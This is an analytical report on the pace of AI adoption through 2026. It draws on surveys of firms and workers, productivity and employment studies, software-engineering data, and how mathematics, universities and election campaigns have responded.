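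The wording of a survey question also affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase that a manager might not apply to a chatbot that drafts emails. It then began asking about AI use in any business function. The reported rate rose from 10% in October to 17% under the new question, and it more than doubled among manufacturers. Plotting the two series as one line would show a burst of adoption that did not happen.

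Allen also considers whether people give accurate answers. Some employees use AI without telling their managers, although Allen doubts this still explains much of the gap. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, which would inflate the 78% figure.

Allen recommends the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms that use AI, and Bick and colleagues' figure for the share of workers who do. The executives' figure is best read as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work. The figure for workers is the most useful of the three for judging a hard take-off, because a firm can count as an adopter when almost nobody there has changed how they work.

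Esposito and Zhang report that the Census Bureau's figure had risen to 24% of firms by October 2026. They note that this is close to the 25% of workers who used computers seven years after the first PCs, but that compares a share of firms with a share of workers.

### The British government's survey

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) shows faster growth than the American surveys of firms. Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. They then held longer interviews with 50 of the businesses, and the report also includes seven case studies, among them a hotel, a coach company and a small charity. The first round, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, was very similar, with 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025. (DSIT is the science and technology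 ministry that commissioned both rounds.)

The share of businesses using at least one AI technology doubled from 16% to 32% between the two survey rounds, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Some of the article's detailed figures, including most of those below, come from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that develops AI for property management.

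| Position of the business | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use it | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers AI irrelevant to it | 51% | 38% |

In 2025 only 5% of businesses were planning to adopt AI, yet the share using it rose by 16 percentage points over the following year. Even if every business with a plan carried it out, at least two-thirds of the increase must have come from businesses that had no plan or thought AI irrelevant. They evidently didn't need long preparation, which is consistent with their adopting mostly simple tools for generating text.

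AI adoption by American firms has been more predictable. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% were using it.

Adoption in Britain varied by industry and firm size. It was 61% in information and communication, 45% in real estate, and 39% in both finance and business services. Among larger firms it was 52%. Of the businesses that used AI or planned to, 81% named administration as an area of use, 71% marketing and 66% IT.

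Only 14% of businesses considered AI of high or critical importance to their operations. Half of the adopters reported a modest rise in overall productivity. Costs fell for 24% of adopters and rose for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate financial effect. These are the businesses' own assessments, which are weaker evidence about productivity than about adoption.

The most common obstacle, cited by 67% of adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt, was a lack of skills or of ideas about how to use AI. Among businesses that did not use AI, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return. These answers give some support to both sides of the argument about barriers. Better AI might well teach people how to use it. But about three-quarters of British adopters had not cut their costs, so their rivals had less reason to adopt AI quickly.

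Other British surveys also give different levels of adoption, as the American ones do. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports official statistics in which the share of firms using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. These statistics cover businesses with at least ten employees, and the average adopter used only 1.6 AI tools. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, in which 54% of firms used AI in March 2026, up from 35% in 2025. About 94% of the respondents were small or medium-sized, so firm size can't explain the high figure. Firms that answer a questionnaire about AI may be more interested in it than firms that don't.

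### Differences between countries

In early 2026, 43% of American workers and around 36% of British workers used AI for their jobs, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cited by Britain's statistics office, the ONS. The rates in France, Germany and Italy were lower than in Britain.

Of the two leading countries, Britain was less than a year behind the United States in workers' use of AI. American use rose from 31% in November 2024 to 41% a year later, so it probably passed the British figure of 36% around the middle of 2025. Electricity and the telephone often took much longer to spread from one country to another, because each country had to build its own network.

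The British and American government surveys of firms use different questions and samples, so they don't show which country's businesses are ahead in using AI. In the British survey, 32% of businesses used AI, compared with under a quarter in the later American one. This seems to reverse the ranking, but the American figures show that a change of wording alone can move the result by seven points. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives that used the same questions in four countries, put the share of firms using AI at 69% overall, far above either government's figure.

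Comparisons between countries are therefore most reliable when the data come from a single research project. Even then, countries with similar shares of users could differ greatly in what people use AI for.

### What pace the surveys imply

The surveys report different levels of adoption, but each can still show how quickly adoption is rising. The last column below gives the time adoption would take to go from 10% to 90% if it continued at its recent pace along the S-shaped curve to a ceiling of 100%.

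| Survey | Earlier reading | Later reading | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers | 31–33% in the second half of 2024 | 45% in the second quarter of 2026 | About 11–17 years |
| American firms | 17% in November 2025 | 24% in October 2026 | About 9 years |
| British firms, official statistics | 12% in 2023 | 35% in 2026 | About 10 years |
| British firms, Chambers of Commerce | 35% in 2025 | 54% in March 2026 | About 6 years |
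| British firms, government survey | 16% in 2025 | 32% in 2026 | About 5 years |

None of these is close to the roughly one year a hard take-off would take. The fastest is close to what people who expect change within a few years would predict, and the slowest is still quicker than the 30 years electric motors took.

The estimates are rough. The range for American workers is wide because the survey figure was 33% in August 2024 but 31% that November, a dip that may be just sampling error. Assuming a lower ceiling would also shorten the time. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. If that 80% is the ceiling, half of those workers were using AI by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared.

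Growth has also slowed considerably. A third of American workers started using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, but the share rose by only another 12 percentage points over about the next two years. The first users may have been people who found chatbots useful and could start without permission, leaving those with more obstacles or less interest. But a much more capable product could speed up adoption again. The growth of chatbot use is weak evidence about how fast firms would adopt an AI that could do a whole job.

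### Whether people who have AI really use it

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that figures like these show rapid diffusion. They accept that companies can now deliver a product to millions of people almost at once, but argue that having access to a product is different from using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example is the claim that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated this from data on website visits in January 2023. ChatGPT was free and took a minute to try, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the number mainly reflected curiosity.

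Early adoption of generative AI was weak evidence of lasting use, but later surveys show that the interest lasted. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job. About 86% of those users, or 35% of all workers, had done so in the previous week, and overall use was still rising. If the early interest had been a passing fad, many more people would have tried AI and stopped.

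The surveys suggest that most users do not use AI heavily. Only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, up from about 9% a year earlier. The total number of users had grown at the same rate, so daily users made up about 29% of all users in both years, and the typical user was apparently not using AI more often. In the executives' survey in Atlanta, 35% of respondents used AI for no more than an hour a week, and 29% used it for one to five hours.

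The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But there are fewer than 3% of individual tasks for which at least half of the people who do the task use AI. A hard take-off would require AI to become the normal way of doing many tasks.

The data show that people use AI rather than merely having access to it, but they don't rule out the objection that most people use it lightly. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested that AI might be spreading more slowly than the PC if we counted hours of use instead of users. Esposito and Zhang's measure can't settle this, because it counts a typist who worked at a computer all day in 1984 the same as someone who asks a chatbot one question a week.

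Narayanan and Kapoor put the share of ChatGPT users who used "thinking" models on a given day at less than 1%. That figure has been out of date since GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The American surveys can't provide a newer figure for workers, because their questions cover AI, generative AI or language models as a whole.

The last objection is that a family or firm that bought a PC made a much more serious commitment than a person who opens ChatGPT. IBM's first PC cost $1,565 in its most basic form, more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone can use a chatbot for free. Newer, higher user counts don't resolve this objection because they don't measure commitment.

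But the low price is also a reason for AI to spread faster, so an estimate of how soon most workers will use AI should include its effect. The objection is stronger against using the number of users to measure how much AI matters to them, since spending would be a better measure of that. In the British government's survey, 65% of the businesses that used AI or planned to use it expected their AI budgets to grow.

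## Whether adoption has changed output, jobs and organisations

By late 2026, AI had changed the way many people do particular tasks, above all in software, but most firms still reported little effect on their output or number of employees. The clearest change in the labour market is that American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

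### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about a tenth of a per cent a year. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

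Sales per employee is a crude measure. If a clerk finishes the invoices in half the time and spends the rest of the day on neater reports, sales stay the same. But executives are unlikely to overlook a reorganisation of their own firm, so the survey is fairly good evidence that few firms had reorganised.

Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives predicted the largest productivity gain, 2.25%. The predicted gains are several times larger than those of the previous three years, but even the American figure comes to less than 1% a year. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

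Firms can forecast only their own staffing, so the Atlanta Fed's (2026) estimates of job losses leave out the extra demand for goods and workers if AI makes people richer. Partly for that reason, the Atlanta Fed considers the estimates too pessimistic. The productivity forecasts may be too low, because someone who uses a chatbot for 1.5 hours a week may have little idea of what agents could do in the accounts department.

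### How deeply organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau asked firms which parts of their business use AI. About 117,000 of the roughly 1.2 million businesses in its sample answered between November 2025 and February 2026. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, and production and distribution were among the least common. Staff who used generative AI mostly used it for writing and editing.

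About two-thirds of the adopters used AI only to help people with their tasks. Most of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks had replaced only a few. Bonney and colleagues found AI-related cuts in employment at 2% of firms. Only one firm in ten answered the survey, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in using it. After accounting for this, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between job cuts and the number of tasks workers used AI for. These are correlations, but they make sense, because an employee who drafts emails faster still has a job to do, whereas a firm that routes all its customer complaints through AI may need fewer people. If that is right, few firms have cut jobs because few use AI that extensively.

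Surveys that count users miss much of the growth in AI use. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version employers buy for their staff. The amount of text it produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew nearly fourfold, doubling about every four and a half months. Over roughly the same period, the share of American workers who used AI rose by only a few percentage points.

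A new model may write longer answers, so more text does not necessarily mean more work. But longer answers alone would not easily explain a fourfold rise within nine months. The figures also cover only one product, and most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells it.

Chatterji and colleagues also analysed 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted the product. Staff in every type of job used it, and people early in their careers sent many more messages than senior staff. The most common uses were writing, communication and bringing information together. People can give these tasks to AI without changing anybody else's job, which helps explain how use can grow quickly while organisations stay much the same.

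### Two findings from 2025, and what came after

For a time, two studies were the standard evidence that generative AI had little effect. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in 2023 and 2024 to official records of pay and working hours. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that any effects were smaller than 1%.

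The other study came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers real tasks from their own projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet they believed it had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

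Both results are dated, because METR's trial ran from February to June 2025, before most programmers used agents, and the Danish surveys are older still. The gap between the developers' estimates and METR's measurements now matters more than the 19% slowdown, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the original trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

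Many developers refused to take part in the trial because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, also put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part admitted to holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured.

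A METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 suggests a much larger effect. The median respondent said AI tripled the speed of their work, while median estimates of how much it raised the work's value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, even though the project hardly needs it.

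These answers are probably too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on more than one question. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

METR now avoids asking people to work without AI, so its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in late November 2026, compared people using two different models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check at once whether a program has become faster. But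 if a change of model makes that much difference, any estimate of AI's effect on programming goes out of date quickly.

### Software engineering as a test case

A hard take-off should appear first in software, where programmers can quickly test AI's output and rarely need a regulator's permission. Much of the early evidence concerned how much code AI writes, which is a poor measure of output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30% of the Python functions (small units of a program) from American contributors to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Yet using AI to that extent raised the number of changes a programmer submitted by only 2.4%.

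#### More code, but not as much more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of code, project tasks and calendars to follow 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Assistants that suggest code had small effects, but agents increased lines of code by 30% and changes sent for review by 23%.

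The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared developers who used AI tools with those who did not. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarises their results.

| Study | Code written | Finished software | Use by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, agents only | 20–30% more, depending on the measure | No significant rise, and at most 12% | No data |
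| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Up to 180% more activity | 50% more projects, 30% more releases | More apps, but no matching rise in downloads or reviews |

The two studies' estimates of the gains differ widely, perhaps because one measures whole firms, including programmers who never used the new tools, and the other measures only people who used them. Both find that most of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing software.

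Chen and Stratton traced the loss to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before the firm uses it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If reviewers can check 100 changes a week, the firm can't release 130, however quickly programmers and agents write them. People who believe in bottlenecks would predict this pattern, and it appeared in an industry with few outside obstacles.

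A firm could ease this bottleneck by letting AI do the first review or by no longer reviewing minor changes, and Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks. The data end in March 2026, so they can't show whether firms have done so with the models released since then. Finding out whether more of the extra code has begun to reach customers would require later data from the same firms.

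#### The staff and structure of software firms

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers was much less precise, so a fall of up to 13.8% remained possible.

New firms show more signs of change than old ones. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning in which start-ups built around AI were smaller than comparable firms, had fewer layers of management and employed a larger share of engineers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that established companies often changed their organisation very little even when individuals became more productive. In open-source projects, which have few managers to persuade, developers who used AI spent more time coding and less time managing the project.

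This fits the idea that a sector may reorganise through new firms replacing old ones. Reorganisation would then take longer than adopting a tool, because the start-ups would have to win customers from firms with thousands of employees.

#### The firms that build AI

Scott Alexander's argument for rapid change relies on the most aggressive adopters, which in software are the AI companies themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

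The result is uncertain. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. But if it is roughly right, at least one organisation has turned AI assistance into much faster output, and METR has measured this in results rather than lines of code. Early in 2026, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the effect grew quickly during the year.

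Anthropic is a very favourable case for AI adoption because its staff know the models better than anyone and it can measure progress with automatic tests. An insurer, by contrast, may have to wait a year for complaints to come in before it knows whether AI has improved its handling of claims.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The largest employment effect that researchers have linked to AI concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are among the exposed jobs.

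Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

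Young people's employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or growing in occupations where people use AI to help them do the task themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

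#### Whether AI is the cause

This explanation fits the timing poorly, because hiring for exposed jobs began to weaken around 2022, when language models could do very little office work. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, points out that the American central bank began to raise interest rates sharply in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. According to a review by the think tank Brookings, a study by Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements for exposed occupations fell from 2022 and that the timing fitted the rise in interest rates better than AI.

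Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. They acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Studies of whole firms find no damage to hiring. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, found no drop in job advertisements at firms or in industries that used more AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 American firms through their payments for AI products. The firms that spent most on AI increased their staff by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12%. But two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which supplied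 the payment data, and new funding may lead a start-up both to buy AI and to hire people.

These results can all be true. A growing firm may hire more young people overall but fewer as junior programmers, and another firm may stop hiring them altogether. AI has therefore probably caused some of the 19% gap, especially in the later years, but nobody has established how much.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. It grew by just under half a percentage point a month up to July 2025 and slightly more slowly after that. This is a serious change for people leaving university, but it does not show the acceleration that a hard take-off would produce.

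### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can make a firm look less productive while it is preparing for large gains. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs. Reorganising a firm around the technology has lasting value, as a new building does, but official statistics mostly don't count this work as investment, so they include the hours spent on it but not what it creates.

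Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom normally produces one unit of output a year. The firm then moves some of them from production to redesigning the work around AI. The last column values each worker's year of redesign at one unit, the output that worker would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Output per production worker | Measured output | Output including redesign |
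|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.03 | 92.7 | 102.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.10 | 104.5 | 109.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 120 | 120 |

In the second year, measured productivity is 7% lower than at the start, although the firm is doing better. In the fourth year, the statistics overstate the firm's growth, because it is now benefiting from earlier redesign work that was not counted as output. Measured output grows by 15%, while output including redesign grows by less than 10%.

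The J-curve is plausible, but people can use it to excuse any disappointing figure. It explains flat productivity only if firms are investing heavily in reorganisation. Most adopters in the Census survey used AI in three functions or fewer, and most executives used it for an hour or two a week. It is therefore more likely that the typical firm has not started reorganising than that it is halfway through. If many firms did start at once, measured productivity might fall for a while even during a hard take-off.

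### Slow spread or the start of a fast one

We would expect weak effects on national output both from slow diffusion and in the first stage of a fast transition. Suppose AI raises output by 20% wherever people have reorganised their work around it, and they have done this for 1% of all work. National output is then 0.2% higher, far too small a rise to notice among the usual fluctuations. The table follows three S-shaped curves for one year from that point.

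| Time from 10% to 90% | Work reorganised a year later | Gain in national output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 years | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 45% | 9% |

All three economies look the same on the first day. After a year, only the fastest stands out clearly in the national accounts, and by then its transition is nearly half complete. Recognising a fast transition early therefore requires measuring reorganisation directly and often. By early 2026 the Census Bureau had asked firms its detailed questions about AI only twice, and at that rate it could miss most of a one-year transition.

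Monthly payroll figures are more useful for telling a fast transition from a slower one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates its employment figures every month by age and exposure to AI. In a fast transition, the gap for young workers should widen at an increasing rate, and experienced workers in the same occupations should start to lose ground. If the gap keeps growing by less than half a point a month and does not extend to workers over 25, that would suggest slower change. A recession could also reduce hiring in exposed jobs, so the employment figures need to be compared with output. If customer service employment fell while firms served as many customers as before, AI would be a much more likely explanation than weak demand.

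## How quickly institutions have changed in response to AI

People have usually changed their own habits within months of getting useful AI, while their institutions have changed their rules much later or not yet. Mathematics comes closest to a hard take-off. By late November 2026, about half of new papers disclosed help from AI, up from 4% in April. Universities and legislatures have changed much more slowly.

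The table lists what prompted each change and how long the response took. "Practice" means what people do, and "policy" means a written rule, which they may ignore. The last row, the move to remote work in 2020, is for comparison.

| Case | Trigger | Response | Time between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians disclose AI use | Models able to do research, early 2026 | About half of new papers, late November 2026 | Under a year | Practice |
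| MIT reviews its teaching | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Committee report, August 2026 | 3 years 9 months | Neither yet across MIT |
| Campaigns run AI-made ads | Realistic AI video with sound, May 2025 | $187 million by the November 2026 elections | 18 months | Practice |
| New York regulates large AI developers | Bill, March 2025 | In force in January 2027 | 22 months | Policy |
| EU regulates high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Applies from December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Policy |
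| Americans work from home | Pandemic, March 2020 | About 60% of paid days, May 2020 | 2 months | Practice |

Some of the starting points are debatable. MIT took three years and nine months if we count from ChatGPT's release, but seven months from the day it appointed the committee.

### Mathematics in 2026

The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use had risen from 4% to 25% by August (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, 2026). In September the mathematician Hendrik De Bie opened all 152 new papers from a five-day period in two fields. He found that 35% disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself, another 5% disclosed using it only for things like language or figures, and 56% had no statement about AI use (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026). By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI use, according to Quanta Magazine's *What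 does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

If this rise followed an S-shaped curve towards 100%, disclosure would go from 10% to 90% in about ten months, which is the pace of a hard take-off. The fastest rise in the surveys of workers and firms implied about five years. The ten-month estimate is rough because the counts come from different people, who may not have defined disclosure in the same way.

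Scientists also appear to use AI writing tools far more often than they disclose it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates from changes in vocabulary that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. Yet researchers at Peking University searched more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of the journals had clear rules on the matter. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that fear of stigma may explain why so few did. A disclosure policy can therefore exist for years with hardly any effect.

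Some of the rise in mathematics may therefore come from people disclosing what they were already doing. But the work has probably changed too. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that leading models became capable of mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour. In August, 6% of new papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to Abrishami. That figure is better evidence of a change in the work than the 25%, because an author who asks a chatbot to check a lemma still works much as before.

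Mathematicians could move this fast because they don't need permission to use a new tool, and they can check a proof without running a trial on people.

#### Rival rules on authorship

Mathematicians have found it harder to agree on who deserves credit. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. The declaration is based on the principle that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Its recommendations include disclosing tools and affirming "the humanity of authorship", according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*.

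The AI companies follow different rules on authorship. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine. Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they would credit an AI system that produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a blog post replying to them, defends human authorship as a political position and concedes that this position doesn't follow from the concept of an author.

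Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, proposed that a model becomes a tool once its developer releases it, so outsiders who use it should disclose that they did but need not list the developer as an author. The blog also gave a hypothetical example in which a researcher writes a paper by email with a student, then learns that the student had mostly been passing the emails to ChatGPT. According to the blog, the student should not be listed as an author, but it would feel strange for the researcher to be the sole author.

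In late October, Torres (2026) still saw no consensus on credit or disclosure, writing in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI in science. Individual organisations have acted without one. The publisher Springer told De Bie's journal that it would require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of the year. arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before publication, bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated text. After the ban, arXiv accepts their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them, as The Aperiodical reports.

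These rules are easy to introduce, because Springer only has to change a submission form. Whether they change practice depends on how editors enforce them and how much detail the rules require. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to make detailed disclosure compulsory and researchers to treat it as part of the research. De Bie wants authors to name the model and the theorem or section it helped with, and to describe what it did there. When De Bie wrote to authors, some refused to name the model.

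#### New arrangements within weeks

Mathematicians have also set up small new structures very quickly. In August 2026, students at Caltech planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic offered $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI matched the offer. About 2,000 people signed an open letter against the event because they feared it would produce many poor papers and let AI companies take credit for students' work. Another 2,000 applied to take part or to judge.

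According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, two professors got the organisers talking to some of the signatories, and by late September the two sides had agreed on a new format. Teams would look for better proofs of old results, and some would then spend two months revising their work with mentors. Both AI companies had dropped out by then. In October, less than three weeks after OpenAI released a large set of proofs, mathematicians opened a public repository where specialists could correct missing citations and unclear arguments.

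Hiring, promotion and doctoral training are much harder to change. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, since a list of papers is no longer good evidence of a candidate's ability. This was still a proposal in October 2026. A department that adopted it would have to persuade deans and referees who are used to counting papers, and most departments hire only once a year.

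The way people do research in mathematics may therefore be going through a hard take-off, while careers and credit in the field still work largely as they did in 2025.

### Universities

MIT appointed a committee on AI in teaching in January 2026. By then students were using AI "frequently and pervasively", according to the committee's report (MIT, 2026). AI could already do many of the weekly problem sets and other assignments. The committee also found signs that students were becoming more isolated as chatbots replaced study groups. Some instructors were considering using AI agents instead of hiring undergraduates as research assistants.

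The committee expects that MIT will probably need to re-examine every subject it teaches. Its recommendations would substantially change daily teaching. For example, Higher Ed Dive reports that students would write by hand in class during the early stages of a project, and instructors would give feedback at each stage instead of waiting for the final version.

MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, released the report on 25 August. In *AI and education*, Kornbluth (2026) called the moment a watershed for all of higher education. But MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026), a letter sent to staff the same day, confirmed that MIT would not require classes to have an AI policy that autumn, although many already had one. Brown University's committee had published its own recommendations in July, so MIT was not unusually late.

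MIT did not impose one rule. The committee argues that a poetry seminar and an architecture studio need different approaches, and it wants departments to choose from a shared set of policies. This is sensible, but it means that hundreds of instructors each have to redesign a course. The academic calendar slows them further, because an instructor who tries a new kind of exam in December may have to wait a year to try an improved one.

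Students have responded faster than universities. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). That implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline sped up. Because most students are partway through a degree, a 12% fall in total enrolment suggests a much larger fall among new students, unless many existing ones also left or switched subjects.

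AI is a likely cause of the fall in computer science enrolment, because hiring of young programmers has dropped so much, but it is not the only one. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the two years, and many graduate students come from abroad, so stricter American visa policies may account for part of it. The fall shows that applicants can turn away from a popular subject within two years, but it is weak evidence of whether computer science departments have changed how they teach.

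### Political campaigns

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Nieman Lab, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, 2026).

The increase is so large mainly because the 2024 figure works out at only about $60,000. The share of all political advertising is a better measure of how normal the practice has become. In late May, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) had identified at least $19.7 million of spending on AI-made ads, about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent on advertising. The project had found 33 of these ads in May and at least 164 by 4 September, with spending of just under $80 million, as Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending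 Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports.

Both counts are too low, because the project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own search for visible signs of AI, and will miss those that look real and carry no label. Some of the increase may also reflect growing press interest, which could have helped the project find more ads. Even with the missed ads included, AI-made ads probably remained a small minority, despite the steep rise. AI was more common behind the scenes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that more than half of campaign consultants say they use it regularly.

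Campaigns have several advantages over a university. Their staff build a new organisation for each election, with few old routines to protect, and they face a rival and a fixed deadline. They also had few rules to wait for. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI although they did not have to. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and groups ran such ads there months earlier, according to PolitiFact.

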